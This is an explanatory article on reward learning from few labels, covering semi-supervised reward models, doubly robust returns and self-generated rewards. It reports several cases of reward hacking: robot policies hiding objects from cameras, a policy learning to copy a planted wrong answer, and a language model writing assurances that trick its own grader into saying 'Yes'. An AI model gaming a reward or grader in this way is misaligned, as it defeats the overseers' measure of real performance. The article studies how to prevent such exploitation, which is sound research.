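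Finn and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In one, a point-sized robot had to get round an obstacle, which was 0.2 units high in the labelled setting and 0.5 in the unlabelled one. In two others, a two-jointed arm had to reach a target. Either the arm's mass varied more widely in the unlabelled settings, or the target's position did and the agent had to find the target in a camera image. In the last, a running robot loosely modelled on a cheetah had to jump a wall that was 0.2 metres high with labels and 0.5 without. The comparisons were a policy trained only in the labelled settings, a policy trained on a reward model fitted to the labels by regression, and an "oracle" policy with access to the true reward everywhere. These are the success rates over a wide range of conditions:

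| Task | Labelled settings only | Reward regression | New method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-link arm, varying mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Two-link arm with camera | 69% | below 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Cheetah jump | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

On the obstacle task and the arm with varying mass, regression did worse than training only in the labelled settings. A policy trained only there learns from a correct reward, and some of its skill carries over. Regression trains the policy in the unlabelled settings, where it needs to perform, but the predicted reward may be wrong there. Finn and colleagues point out that the agent may visit different states in the two kinds of setting. To get round a taller obstacle, for example, the robot probably has to pass through positions it rarely visited near the low one, so the reward model has little data for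 predicting their reward.

That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The oracle used the true reward and still succeeded only 36 percent of the time on the obstacle task, so most of regression's shortfall there must have another cause. Finn and colleagues suggest that the true reward is not always the best one to learn from when training is short or the network is small. For example, a reward for being near the goal can leave a robot stuck against a wall that stands between it and the goal. The inferred reward changes as the policy improves, which may guide the policy towards the goal in easier stages. This would explain why the new method beat the oracle on these two tasks. However, the oracle had only 250 trials on the obstacle task and might have caught up with more.

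The success rates show that a skill can carry over to taller walls and heavier arms without new labels. None of the four tasks contained a signal that the robot could easily raise without completing the task, so the results don't show whether the method would keep an agent from pressing its own reward button.

### Filling in rewards in a log of past behaviour

Robots are slow and can break things, so much of the later work uses offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed log of past episodes. Unlabelled logs are often plentiful. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) studied how few labels such a log needs. A simulated robot arm used camera images to put an object in a box, insert one object into another, slide an object, or stack a banana. Each task had a log of about 8,000 episodes, half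 available for learning the reward. A step earned 1 if the task was solved at that point and 0 otherwise.

For each task, their reward model received step-by-step labels for between 16 and 47 successful episodes. They labelled every step of the remaining episodes as zero, although some of those episodes had succeeded. If R(s) is the model's estimate of the probability that the task is solved in state s, training minimises

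−r log R(s) − (1 − r) log(1 − R(s))

on a step with label r, and −log(1 − R(s)) on an unlabelled step. Policies trained on the resulting predictions came close to policies trained on the true reward in all four tasks. Without the zeros, the same labels sometimes produced policies no better than ones that simply imitated the successful episodes. Giving that version eight times as many labels helped but seldom closed the gap.

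The zeros did little harm because most of them were correct. Each episode ended 20 steps after the arm solved the task, or after 400 steps if it didn't, so even a successful episode had only a few steps that should have had a 1. The zeros also gave the model thousands of examples of ordinary failure, which the labelled successes could not provide.

The savings are somewhat smaller than they look, because Konyushkova and colleagues also labelled between 59 and 101 further episodes per task to choose among reward models. This brings the total to roughly 100, still under 3 percent of the episodes available for learning the reward. They also tried labelling episodes as successful without marking when the success occurred. They assumed that success came after a fixed point in the episode, then split the data in two and repeatedly used the model trained on each half to relabel the other. With 181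 to 371 successful episodes, this worked about as well as the step-by-step labels.

When unlabelled successes are common, the false zeros matter more. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses a correction from a field called positive-unlabelled learning. If a share η of all episodes are successes, the average penalty on unlabelled episodes is a mixture of η parts success and 1 − η parts failure. Known successes show what the first part looks like, so the learner can subtract it:

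(1 − η) · (penalty on failures) = (penalty on unlabelled episodes) − η · (penalty on known successes).

The remainder is the penalty the learner would have calculated if somebody had picked out the failures by hand. η is usually unknown, so the paper sets it to 0.5.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did without a reward model. They gave every unlabelled step a reward of zero, the lowest possible in their tasks, and trained the policy directly on that. They also tried a version that uses only those unlabelled steps whose estimated value is high compared with the labelled ones. The table gives their scores on a simulated hopping robot and on a four-legged "ant" in a maze, where the labelled data came from experts:

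| Task and source of unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Predicted rewards | Zeros | Zeros on selected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behaviour | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 81.5 |
| Hopper, mediocre behaviour | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 78.3 |
| Ant, medium maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| Ant, large maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 47.1 |

An obviously wrong reward of zero surprisingly beat a predicted one, which Yu and colleagues explain by the direction of the errors. A reward of zero can only be too low, so a policy gains nothing by seeking out steps where it is wrong. A predicted reward is sometimes too high, and because training favours high rewards, the policy drifts towards those steps. This is over-optimisation of a learned reward, and it seems to have done more harm here than the bias from the zeros.

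Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero can hurt performance. When the labelled hopper data were mediocre and the unlabelled data random, adding the zero-reward data cut the score from 28.7 to 9.9. On a door-closing task, agents trained with predicted rewards succeeded 99 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for agents trained with zeros. The method also depends on the log being fixed, so that the agent can't affect which steps have labels, as the plant-watering robot could.

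Results also depend on how strongly the algorithm optimises the predicted reward. Konyushkova and colleagues trained their policies with an algorithm that imitates actions from the log and gives more weight to those that seem valuable. When they switched to D4PG, which optimises estimated value more directly, it failed completely on the learned reward. With the true reward, D4PG had done reasonably well on two of the four tasks and scored above zero on the other two. The researchers suggest that imitation makes the first algorithm robust to errors in the reward. If so, their results are partly due to the policy staying close to behaviour already in the log, which also limited how far it could improve.

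### Treating rare rewards as missing ones

Researchers have since applied similar methods to problems where no reward is missing. Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, use them on Atari games where points are rare. They train a model on the few steps that earned points and use it to assign rewards to steps that earned none, a practice called reward shaping.

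The reward model chooses from the set of non-zero rewards that the agent has already collected. For each step, it computes a confidence score for every reward in the set by averaging two estimates, one based on the current state and action and the other on the next state. If the highest score passes a threshold, the step gets the corresponding reward. Otherwise, its reward stays zero. A threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 worked best. To learn from the zero-reward steps, the model is trained to give the same reward to two altered copies of the same state, one with slight noise and one with heavier distortion. This technique comes from image recognition, where blurring a picture slightly doesn't change what it shows.

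Li and colleagues report better scores than an earlier supervised method on all five games they tried. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are extremely rare, the best score was nearly twice as high. They averaged over only three to five runs, and the spread was large. For three of the games and a robot-arm task, they also plot the highest score reached so far, which can never go down, so these plots could not show over-optimisation.

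Because the zeros in these games are real rewards, replacing one with a positive number changes what the agent is maximising. An agent could in principle collect invented rewards by repeatedly visiting states that resemble a rewarding one. Li and colleagues acknowledge reward hacking as a general risk of shaping, but they did not test for it. Their evidence is about learning faster when feedback is rare.

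### When the policy exploits the predicted reward

Most of these experiments measure how well a policy generalises or how many labels it needs. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, looked directly for exploitation of the learned reward. They fitted a reward model to labelled episodes from different stages of an earlier agent's training, then trained new policies on its predictions. A simulated walker learned to hold a walking pose without moving. A robot arm meant to lift a toy banana dropped it once the gripper was out of the camera's view, because the model kept predicting a high reward. In a block-stacking task, the arm hid all the objects from the camera.

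In each case the policy had reached states unlike anything in the labelled data, where the model's predictions were unreliable. Xu and Denil's solution uses unlabelled experience to recognise such states. They train a classifier D to estimate whether a state is one where the reward model can be trusted, and set the reward to zero elsewhere:

r̂(s) = r(s) if D(s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The labelled states serve as examples of reliable predictions. The agent's own experience includes both familiar and unfamiliar states, so Xu and Denil treat it as unlabelled and apply the same kind of correction for η as before. When they treated all of it as unreliable, the classifier gradually learned to recognise only the exact labelled examples, and performance fell. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models also failed on the walking task after a good start, because none of the models was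 reliable in the new states. With the corrected classifier, lifting policies did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and the stacking policy also performed well.

This is the best evidence among the earlier control experiments that unlabelled episodes can reduce exploitation as well as save labels. But it applies only to errors in unfamiliar states. The reward button is a harder case, because presses accompany good work throughout the labelled data. A forced press might look familiar, so the classifier would let its reward through. The labelled data also included episodes from a fully trained agent, so the new policies didn't have to find better behaviour than the classifier already recognised. A policy that found better behaviour might have earned no reward for it. One alternative is to keep collecting labels during training and use them to correct the reward model's average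 error.

By 2026, robotics researchers were building much larger reward models. *Robometer* (2026) presents one for 21 kinds of robot, trained on more than a million recorded attempts. Expert attempts carry a progress score, but many failures carry none, and the model also learns from preferences between whole attempts. *Large Reward Models* (2026) treats later frames in a successful video as closer to completion than earlier ones, so nobody has to label the frames. Researchers still use small reward models too. *MemReward*, for instance, spreads labels across language-model responses, and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) fits a reward model to a few labels on logged data before offline training, much as Konyushkova and colleagues did.

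Larger models have not stopped policies from exploiting learned rewards. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which the only reward came from a general vision-language model that had not been adapted to the task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often marked the task as finished when it wasn't, and the policy learned to produce the scenes that caused this error.

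The exploitation can be harder to spot when the policy is also improving. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot policy trained against Robometer to open a drawer raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also acted on the wrong object more often. Robometer could distinguish successes from failures, and success rose during training, so the policy passed both usual checks. The same thing happened with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

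*CriticHack* traces this to how the reward model ranks failures. Acting on the wrong object scored lower than success but higher than the policy's other failures. Training therefore turned some of those other failures into successes and others into confident actions on the wrong object. A reward model that scores success highest can still encourage a mistake if the mistake scores better than what the policy would otherwise have done.

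Designers can check for this pattern before training by looking at how the reward model scores the initial policy's attempts. *CriticHack* also offers a fix that needs no new labels. The reward model scores each attempt again on images edited to put every object the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, so the robot gets no credit for moving the wrong object. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures in both simulated tasks and on the physical robot, but it works only for mistakes that designers have anticipated.

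## Combining a few true rewards with a cheap proxy

Designers who can keep labelling a small share of episodes with true rewards during training can combine those rewards with the proxy reward in one training signal. Whether this prevents over-optimisation depends largely on how they combine the two.

### Using the proxy wherever a label is missing

The obvious method, simple substitution, gives each labelled episode its true reward and every other episode its proxy reward. Write Y for an episode's true reward, P for its proxy reward and ρ for the label rate. If labels fall at random, the episode's average training reward is

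ρY + (1 − ρ)P.

At a label rate of 5 percent, the proxy supplies 95 percent of what the policy learns to maximise. Suppose the policy can either work honestly or use an exploit with a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. The exploit pays better as long as

(1 − ρ)(P_exploit − P_honest) > ρ(Y_honest − Y_exploit).

Call the difference in proxy rewards the proxy gap and the difference in true rewards the true gap. Solving for ρ, the exploit pays whenever

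ρ < proxy gap / (proxy gap + true gap).

As an illustrative example, let the exploit score 0.96 by the proxy and 0.30 in truth, and let honest work score 0.63 by the proxy and 0.95 in truth. The proxy gap is 0.33 and the true gap is 0.65, so the threshold is 0.33/0.98, or about 34 percent. These are the average training rewards at several label rates:

| Label rate | Exploit | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
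| 5% | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 34% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Below the threshold, labels reduce the exploit's advantage without removing it. The policy may take longer to adopt the exploit, but it still gains by doing so.

The threshold is higher for exploits that do less damage. An exploit with the same proxy gap that lowers true reward by only 0.05 still increases expected training reward until the label rate reaches 87 percent. Designers therefore can't choose a safe label rate without knowing which exploits the policy will find. They can shrink the proxy reward to lower the threshold, but this also weakens whatever useful signal the proxy provides. Halving the proxy reward in the earlier example would lower the threshold to 20 percent and halve that signal.

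Simple substitution works much better when the proxy's errors are random. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the proxy accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever the answer looks like. Its average is then a + (1 − a − b)Y, and the average training reward becomes

(1 − ρ)a + [ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − a − b)]Y.

If a + b is less than 1, this always rises with Y. The policy has nothing to exploit, although the signal is weaker.

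That may be why *MemReward* came close to the performance of full labelling with true rewards for only 20 percent of attempts. When Luo and colleagues flipped each predicted reward with a probability of 30 percent, the average score fell by only 0.72 points, and at 50 percent it fell by 1.01. A reward flipped half the time is random, so using the predictions instead of random rewards raised the score by only about a point in that test. Most of the performance must have come from the true labels and the model's existing ability.

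Gupta and Joshi (2026) draw the same distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that score language models' answers. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test even though the rewards were reversed for 40 percent of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9 percent. Random errors can do more harm than this, and a different model collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed.

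Errors that a policy can trigger are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker. But the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The threshold formula may explain this, since using such a trigger earns 0.5 on average, and a policy that can answer most questions correctly earns more by doing so.

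Adding predicted labels to true ones can be worse than using the true labels alone. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models to predict which of two responses people prefer, using human labels for 5 percent of the pairs and a "teacher" model's labels for the rest. With the human labels alone, accuracy was 66 percent. Adding labels from a teacher that agreed with people 82 percent of the time raised this to 71 percent, but a teacher that agreed 66 percent of the time lowered it to 64 percent, and one that agreed half the time lowered it to 55 percent.

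### The doubly robust return

A better method gives each label enough weight to represent the episodes that have none. Let g be a prediction of the episode's true reward, which may be the proxy reward itself or the output of a reward model. Let V be 1 if the episode receives a label and 0 otherwise. The doubly robust return is

R = g + (V/ρ)(Y − g).

Every episode receives its predicted reward, and a labelled episode also receives the prediction's error divided by the label rate ρ. At a label rate of 5 percent, this multiplies the error by 20, because each labelled episode represents 20 episodes.

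For a given episode, Y and g are fixed and only V is random. V averages ρ, so

E[R] = g + (ρ/ρ)(Y − g) = Y.

The average is the true reward, however bad the prediction. The variance of V is ρ(1 − ρ), and the formula multiplies V by (Y − g)/ρ, so

Var(R) = ρ(1 − ρ)(Y − g)²/ρ² = (1/ρ − 1)(Y − g)².

A bad prediction therefore makes the return noisier without changing its average.

A proxy might give a score of 0.96 to a wrong answer whose true reward is 0. If g is the proxy and ρ is 0.05, the answer receives 0.96 when unlabelled and 0.96 − 20 × 0.96 = −18.24 when labelled. On average, 19 out of 20 such answers are unlabelled, and their rewards add up to 18.24, which the labelled answer's reward cancels exactly. With simple substitution, the labelled answer would receive 0, and the average reward for these wrong answers would be 0.91.

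Designers can also discard the unlabelled episodes by setting g to 0. The return is then VY/ρ, which is 0 without a label and 20 times the true reward with one. Its average is also Y, so this version is equally safe from exploitation of the proxy. The difference is in the noise:

| Answer and prediction | Return if unlabelled | Return if labelled | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
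| Wrong, g = 0.96 | 0.96 | −18.24 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Right, g = 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, g = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, g = 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 4.4 |

A prediction is worth using if its average squared error is smaller than the average of Y², which on right-or-wrong tasks is the success rate. This condition is easy to meet when the policy usually succeeds. If the policy is right 80 percent of the time, predicting 0.8 for every answer has an average squared error of 0.16, well below the threshold of 0.8, even though that prediction does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

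The correct average matters because of how reinforcement learning uses the return. In the simplest algorithms, an episode changes the policy in proportion to (R − b)∇log π, where b is a baseline that does not depend on the action. If V is independent of the episode, then

E[(R − b)∇log π] = E[(Y − b)∇log π].

The average update is the same as if every episode had a label. Statisticians call g a control variate, a quantity that reduces noise in an estimate without changing its average. A policy that learns to raise g gets no more reward on average. So designers can include the proxy in the reward on every episode and still train the policy to maximise only the true reward, much as Christiano's argument requires for the reward button.

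The name "doubly robust" comes from statistics. If the real label rate is ρ′ but the formula uses ρ, the average return is g + (ρ′/ρ)(Y − g). This equals Y if either ρ or the prediction g is exactly right. In training, designers set the label rate, so they don't need to rely on the prediction.

The prediction g needs to be made before the episode's label is used. Suppose the reward model has already memorised the labelled episodes when it supplies g. On those episodes Y − g is 0, so the return is Y, while unlabelled episodes still receive g. This is the same as simply substituting predictions for the missing labels, and it has the same bias. Wang's proof that the return is unbiased therefore requires g to come from a model fitted only to earlier data.

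The same idea can help measure an average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, which averages the predictions for a large unlabelled sample and adds the average error found in a small labelled one. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are not. The method can also multiply every prediction by a weight λ, and a suitable λ guarantees that the estimate is no noisier than one from the labels alone. The equivalent in the doubly robust return is to replace g with λg, so that a poor proxy counts for less.

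More accurate predictions save more labels. At low label rates the variance is roughly (Y − g)²/ρ, so halving the typical error gives the same variance with a quarter of the labels. The saving may be limited when the proxy is another language model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cites a proof that a judge no stronger than the system it grades can't cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

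### A test with a planted exploit

Wang compared these methods by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic. The model had to evaluate expressions with one to three operations. Each prompt also included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30 percent of the time. The true reward was based on whether the model's final answer was correct, which a program could check.

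The proxy reward was half an estimate of correctness and half a bonus of 1 for giving the classmate's answer:

P = 0.5 × (estimated probability of being right) + 0.5 × (1 if the answer matches the suggestion, otherwise 0).

The estimate came from a small classifier that took the original model's internal representation of the response as input. Wang fitted and tested it on 4,096 labelled responses from before training. The bonus, which is the planted exploit, is the same whether the suggestion is right or wrong, so proxy data alone can't show that copying is a mistake, as in the impossibility result for learners without labels.

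There were 39 runs, three for each combination of method and label rate, and each run trained on 25,600 responses. All of them included a KL penalty, which is a charge for moving the policy away from a reference policy, here the original model. One set of proxy-only runs made this penalty ten times larger. The results below are averages over three runs. "Accuracy during training" is the average over nine checks, from the start of training to the end:

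| Training reward | Labels used in training | Final accuracy | Accuracy during training | Answers matching the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 | 31.8% | 40.6% | 99.7% |
| Proxy only, tenfold KL penalty | 0 | 79.8% | 81.7% | 42.2% |
| Simple substitution, 5% labelled | 1,242 | 32.0% | 42.3% | 99.3% |
| Simple substitution, 20% labelled | 5,145 | 44.8% | 63.7% | 85.3% |
| Unlabelled discarded, 5% labelled | 1,288 | 97.5% | 90.1% | 31.7% |
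| Unlabelled discarded, 20% labelled | 5,060 | 96.9% | 93.6% | 31.8% |
| Doubly robust, 5% labelled | 1,263 | 96.5% | 93.8% | 32.2% |
| Doubly robust, recalibrated, 5% labelled | 1,288 | 98.1% | 94.9% | 31.4% |
| True reward on every response | 25,600 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 31.5% |

Proxy-only training clearly over-optimised the proxy. The proxy reward rose to 0.96 while accuracy fell from a peak of 82 percent to 32 percent, close to the accuracy of a policy that always copies. In two of the three runs, the model was most accurate before training began. The larger KL penalty slowed the decline, but accuracy still fell from a peak of 85 percent to 80 percent, and the model never got much better at the arithmetic.

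Simple substitution failed at both label rates, as expected below the threshold. A policy that answers correctly earns a proxy reward of roughly 0.63 on this task, so the illustrative threshold of 34 percent is about right here. At 20 percent, copying had a smaller advantage, and the policy had not fully adopted it by the end of training. Wang did not try substitution above the threshold, so we don't know whether it would have worked there.

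The doubly robust return prevented the collapse, which substitution had failed to do with the same number of labels. The recalibrated version did best. It grouped responses by number of operations and proxy score, and replaced the score with an estimate based largely on how often earlier labelled responses in the same group had been right. It also labelled some groups more often than others. Recalibration makes (Y − g)² smaller. If responses with a proxy score of 0.96 are right only 30 percent of the time, a prediction near 0.3 needs much smaller corrections than one of 0.96.

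Discarding the unlabelled responses also prevented the collapse. Its final accuracy was 97.5 percent, compared with 96.5 percent for the plain doubly robust return, but with three runs each, that difference could easily be chance. The proxy made learning faster. At the same label rate, accuracy during training was between 94.6 and 95.1 percent in every recalibrated run and between 89.4 and 90.6 percent in every run that discarded unlabelled responses. Some of this advantage may have little to do with the proxy's information about individual answers, because predicting the overall success rate for every response would also have reduced the noise, although none of the runs tested that.

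The 5 percent figure leaves out the 4,096 labels used to build the proxy. With those included, the recalibrated method used 5,384 labels, about 21 percent as many as labelling every response in training. The runs that discarded unlabelled responses at a 20 percent label rate used close to the same number, 5,060, but the recalibrated method still learned slightly faster, averaging 94.9 percent during training against their 93.6 percent. A designer who has no proxy yet and only wants to avoid the exploit would have done well with the method that needed the fewest labels, 1,288 in total. The labels needed to build a proxy matter less in a longer training run, or where a proxy already exists.

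This is good evidence that how designers combine labels with a proxy can determine whether training succeeds, and Wang had recorded the main predictions before the full run. But the model was small and the labels were always right. Every prompt also contained the answer to copy, which made the exploit easy for the model to find and easy to detect with labels. An exploit that a large model discovers on its own may be rare at first, or may get high scores from the evaluator as well as the proxy. The doubly robust return equals the label on average, so it offers no protection against mistaken labels.

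The experiment also did not test the natural alternative of updating a reward model with new labels and using its predictions directly as the reward. In other experiments, Wang compared this method with the doubly robust return and found no significant difference on any of seven simulated tasks in which an agent had to remember earlier clues. Neither method learned most of these tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about exploitation. Where both succeeded, the updated model had become accurate enough that the doubly robust correction made no noticeable difference.

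### Accepting some bias to reduce the noise

Each training step in the arithmetic experiment used 128 responses, so a label rate of 5 percent gave about six labels per step. Those six had to correct the predictions for all the other responses. If an exploit appears in 1 percent of responses, only about one response in 2,000 both contains it and has a label. A run of 25,600 responses would have about 13 such labelled responses, and the exploit would earn its full proxy reward in the steps between them. The updates are still correct on average, and the exploit is labelled more often as it spreads, but individual updates can point the wrong way for some time.

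More unlabelled episodes can't solve this. Frankel and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of unbiased methods that includes the doubly robust one, the variance of an update can't fall below S/n, where n is the number of labelled examples in the batch and S is the noise per example that the predictions don't explain. Unlimited predictions give a precise estimate of the average prediction, but measuring how far that average is from the true value requires labels.

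Their method, *ABC-Align*, therefore applies only a fraction a of the correction. Let B be the size of the error that the predictions would cause in the average update if nobody corrected them. With plentiful unlabelled data, the fraction that gives the smallest expected squared error is

a = B²/(B² + S/n).

If the predictions are nearly unbiased, a is close to 0 and the method relies mostly on the predictions. If they are badly biased, a is close to 1 and the method applies nearly the full correction. For example, with B² = 0.01 and S/n = 0.02, the best value of a is one third. The expected squared error is then about 0.007, compared with 0.02 for the unbiased method.

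For exploitation, the remaining bias is a problem. With a fixed fraction a, the average reward of an episode is

aY + (1 − a)g,

which is the formula for simple substitution with a in place of the label rate. The same threshold applies, so in the illustrative example the exploit pays whenever a is below 34 percent. *ABC-Align* adjusts a during training by estimating B from current behaviour. Before the policy finds an exploit, the predictions may look accurate, so a may be low at the point when the exploit first becomes available. As the exploit spreads, B and a should both rise, but a planted exploit like the one in the arithmetic experiment would be needed to test whether they rise soon enough.

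Frankel and colleagues tested the method under milder conditions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and used a noisy reward model to score the prompts that had no trusted labels. The method reached 72.1 percent accuracy with labels on 5 percent of prompts and 75.2 percent with labels on 30 percent. An unbiased method was 1.5 to 2 points behind. Simple pooling did worse, as did discarding the unlabelled prompts. These results support accepting some bias when the predictions are noisy, but the experiment did not include a planted exploit.

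In the reward-model experiment, *ABC-Align* reached 71 percent even with a teacher that agreed with people only half the time, compared with 66 percent for the human labels alone. A teacher at chance level provides almost no information, so some of the method's advantage probably comes from making smaller or smoother updates.

### When the average stops being correct

The doubly robust return averages to the true reward only if episodes are labelled at random. Suppose the formula uses a label rate of 5 percent but evaluators examine exploits only 2.5 percent of the time, perhaps because they choose episodes that look suspicious and the exploits look excellent. A wrong answer with a predicted reward of 0.96 then receives 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 on average. On a hard task where honest work succeeds less than 48 percent of the time, the exploit receives more reward on average. Unequal label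 rates are acceptable if designers know each episode's probability of being labelled and use it in place of ρ.

Some corrections don't need labels on current episodes. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a reward model accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, and uses those rates to undo the average effect of the errors. This improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming compared with using the same reward models uncorrected.

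Their correction assumes that, for a given prompt, all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. An exploit breaks this assumption. Suppose both error rates are 10 percent. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward and dividing by 0.8 gives wrong answers an average of 0 and right answers an average of 1. If the policy then finds a phrase that makes the reward model accept any answer, every wrong answer containing the phrase gets 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, which is more than a right answer without the phrase gets on average. The doubly robust return avoids this because its labels come from the current policy's answers.

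The rest of the training algorithm can also undo the correction. Wang notes that the proof covers only the reward. He also notes that PPO, a popular algorithm, is biased even with exact rewards, partly because it limits how much each batch can change the policy. The arithmetic experiment used a simpler algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. This algorithm still capped the size of each update, which can weaken large corrections, but the doubly robust runs learned almost as well as those with every label.

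The problem is more serious in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Frankel and colleagues point out that combining true and predicted rewards before this division does not give the intended correction, because the standard deviation depends on the rewards, which makes the division nonlinear.

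An invented example shows how much this can matter. In a group of eight responses, four use an exploit and are wrong, with a proxy reward of 0.96, and four are right, with a proxy reward of 0.63. The proxy serves as g, and each response has a 5 percent chance of being labelled. About 66 percent of such groups contain no label, and in those GRPO gives each exploit a score of +1 and each right answer −1. When exactly one response has a label, the correction is large, but it also inflates the standard deviation by which GRPO divides, so the four exploits average only about −0.3. Groups with more labels are rare, and the exploits' average there cannot be lower than −1. Over all groups the exploits therefore average at least +0.5, so training favours them. Without the division they would average −0.5, and training would discourage them.

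Frankel and colleagues avoid this by normalising the true and predicted rewards separately, then combining the resulting updates. This requires trusted labels for every response in a group, so designers using GRPO have to label whole groups instead of spreading the same number of labels over individual responses.

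## Training language models when most prompts have no answer key

Labelling a group of responses is easy if the prompt comes with an answer key. For example, the model writes several responses to a mathematics question, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each one whose final answer matches the key. But writing the key is expensive, particularly in fields such as medicine and finance, so designers may have a few thousand questions with keys and many more without.

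When a question has no answer key, training can use a self-generated reward, a proxy reward computed from the model's own outputs. The reward can be based on whether an answer matches the majority of the model's sampled answers, how confident the model is in the text it wrote, or whether the model judges the answer to be correct. Each option assumes that the model favours right answers over wrong ones.

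That assumption can fail badly. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time. In a group of eight responses, the wrong answer wins the vote outright about 59 percent of the time and loses about 17 percent of the time. Training on the majority answer therefore makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins later votes more often. If the percentages were reversed, the same process would help. A model can also exploit the vote on every question by always answering "0", because its answers then all match.

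### Training with no labels at all

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested two self-generated rewards by training Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science or graph puzzles. Rewarding the model's confidence led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved at science for a while, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output.

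Wrong answer keys did much less damage. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the keys wrong, but at 50 percent, Llama models got worse, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. One likely reason for the difference is that a wrong key stays fixed during training, whereas the majority answer changes with the policy, so the model can make it easier to match.

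Whether a model learns from majority voting also depends on its earlier training. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters did so only after fine-tuning on worked solutions that included the full reasoning, and fine-tuning on the final solutions alone was not enough. But the worked solutions covered 43,500 questions and all had correct final answers, so this approach needs far more checked answers than the semi-supervised methods below.

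In the same experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 percentage points on a standard mathematics test from reinforcement learning on just eight questions with answer keys. Much of a semi-supervised method's gain may therefore come from its labelled questions, so it should be compared with a baseline trained on those questions alone.

### A model that grades its own answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used the model's own verdict as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. After each response, the same model read the problem, the response and the final answer, and then the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was

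r = log p(Yes),

where p(Yes) is the probability that the model would reply "Yes". It saw no answer keys.

Accuracy began at about 30 percent and soon passed 90 percent, closely matching a model trained with every answer key. Rentschler and Roberts then kept training for much longer, and the reward continued to rise while accuracy collapsed.

The model had learned to write responses that made it output "Yes". Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the right answer is $3. The model gave the answer as 12 while still restating the problem, then stated that the order came to $18 and wrote "18 - 18 + 12 = 12".

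A separate grader did not reliably solve the problem. Grading with a frozen copy of the original model gave results similar to self-grading. With two other small models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

Rentschler and Roberts next averaged log p(Yes) over four graders: the model itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. A very low probability from one grader lowers this average sharply. If three graders give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.01, the average is about −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 that results when all four give it 0.5. Even so, the model found templates that most of the graders accepted, and accuracy collapsed again. The graders were different models but shared weaknesses.

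Showing the grader the correct answers to a fraction of the training problems did work. On those problems, the answer appeared in the grader's prompt before the question about correctness. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when the answer was shown on 10 percent of problems, and declined only slightly when it was shown on 1 percent.

This method changes the grader's input, whereas the doubly robust return corrects the reward itself. The reward on every problem still comes from the grader, which doesn't have the answer to most of them, so the average reward is not guaranteed to equal the true average.

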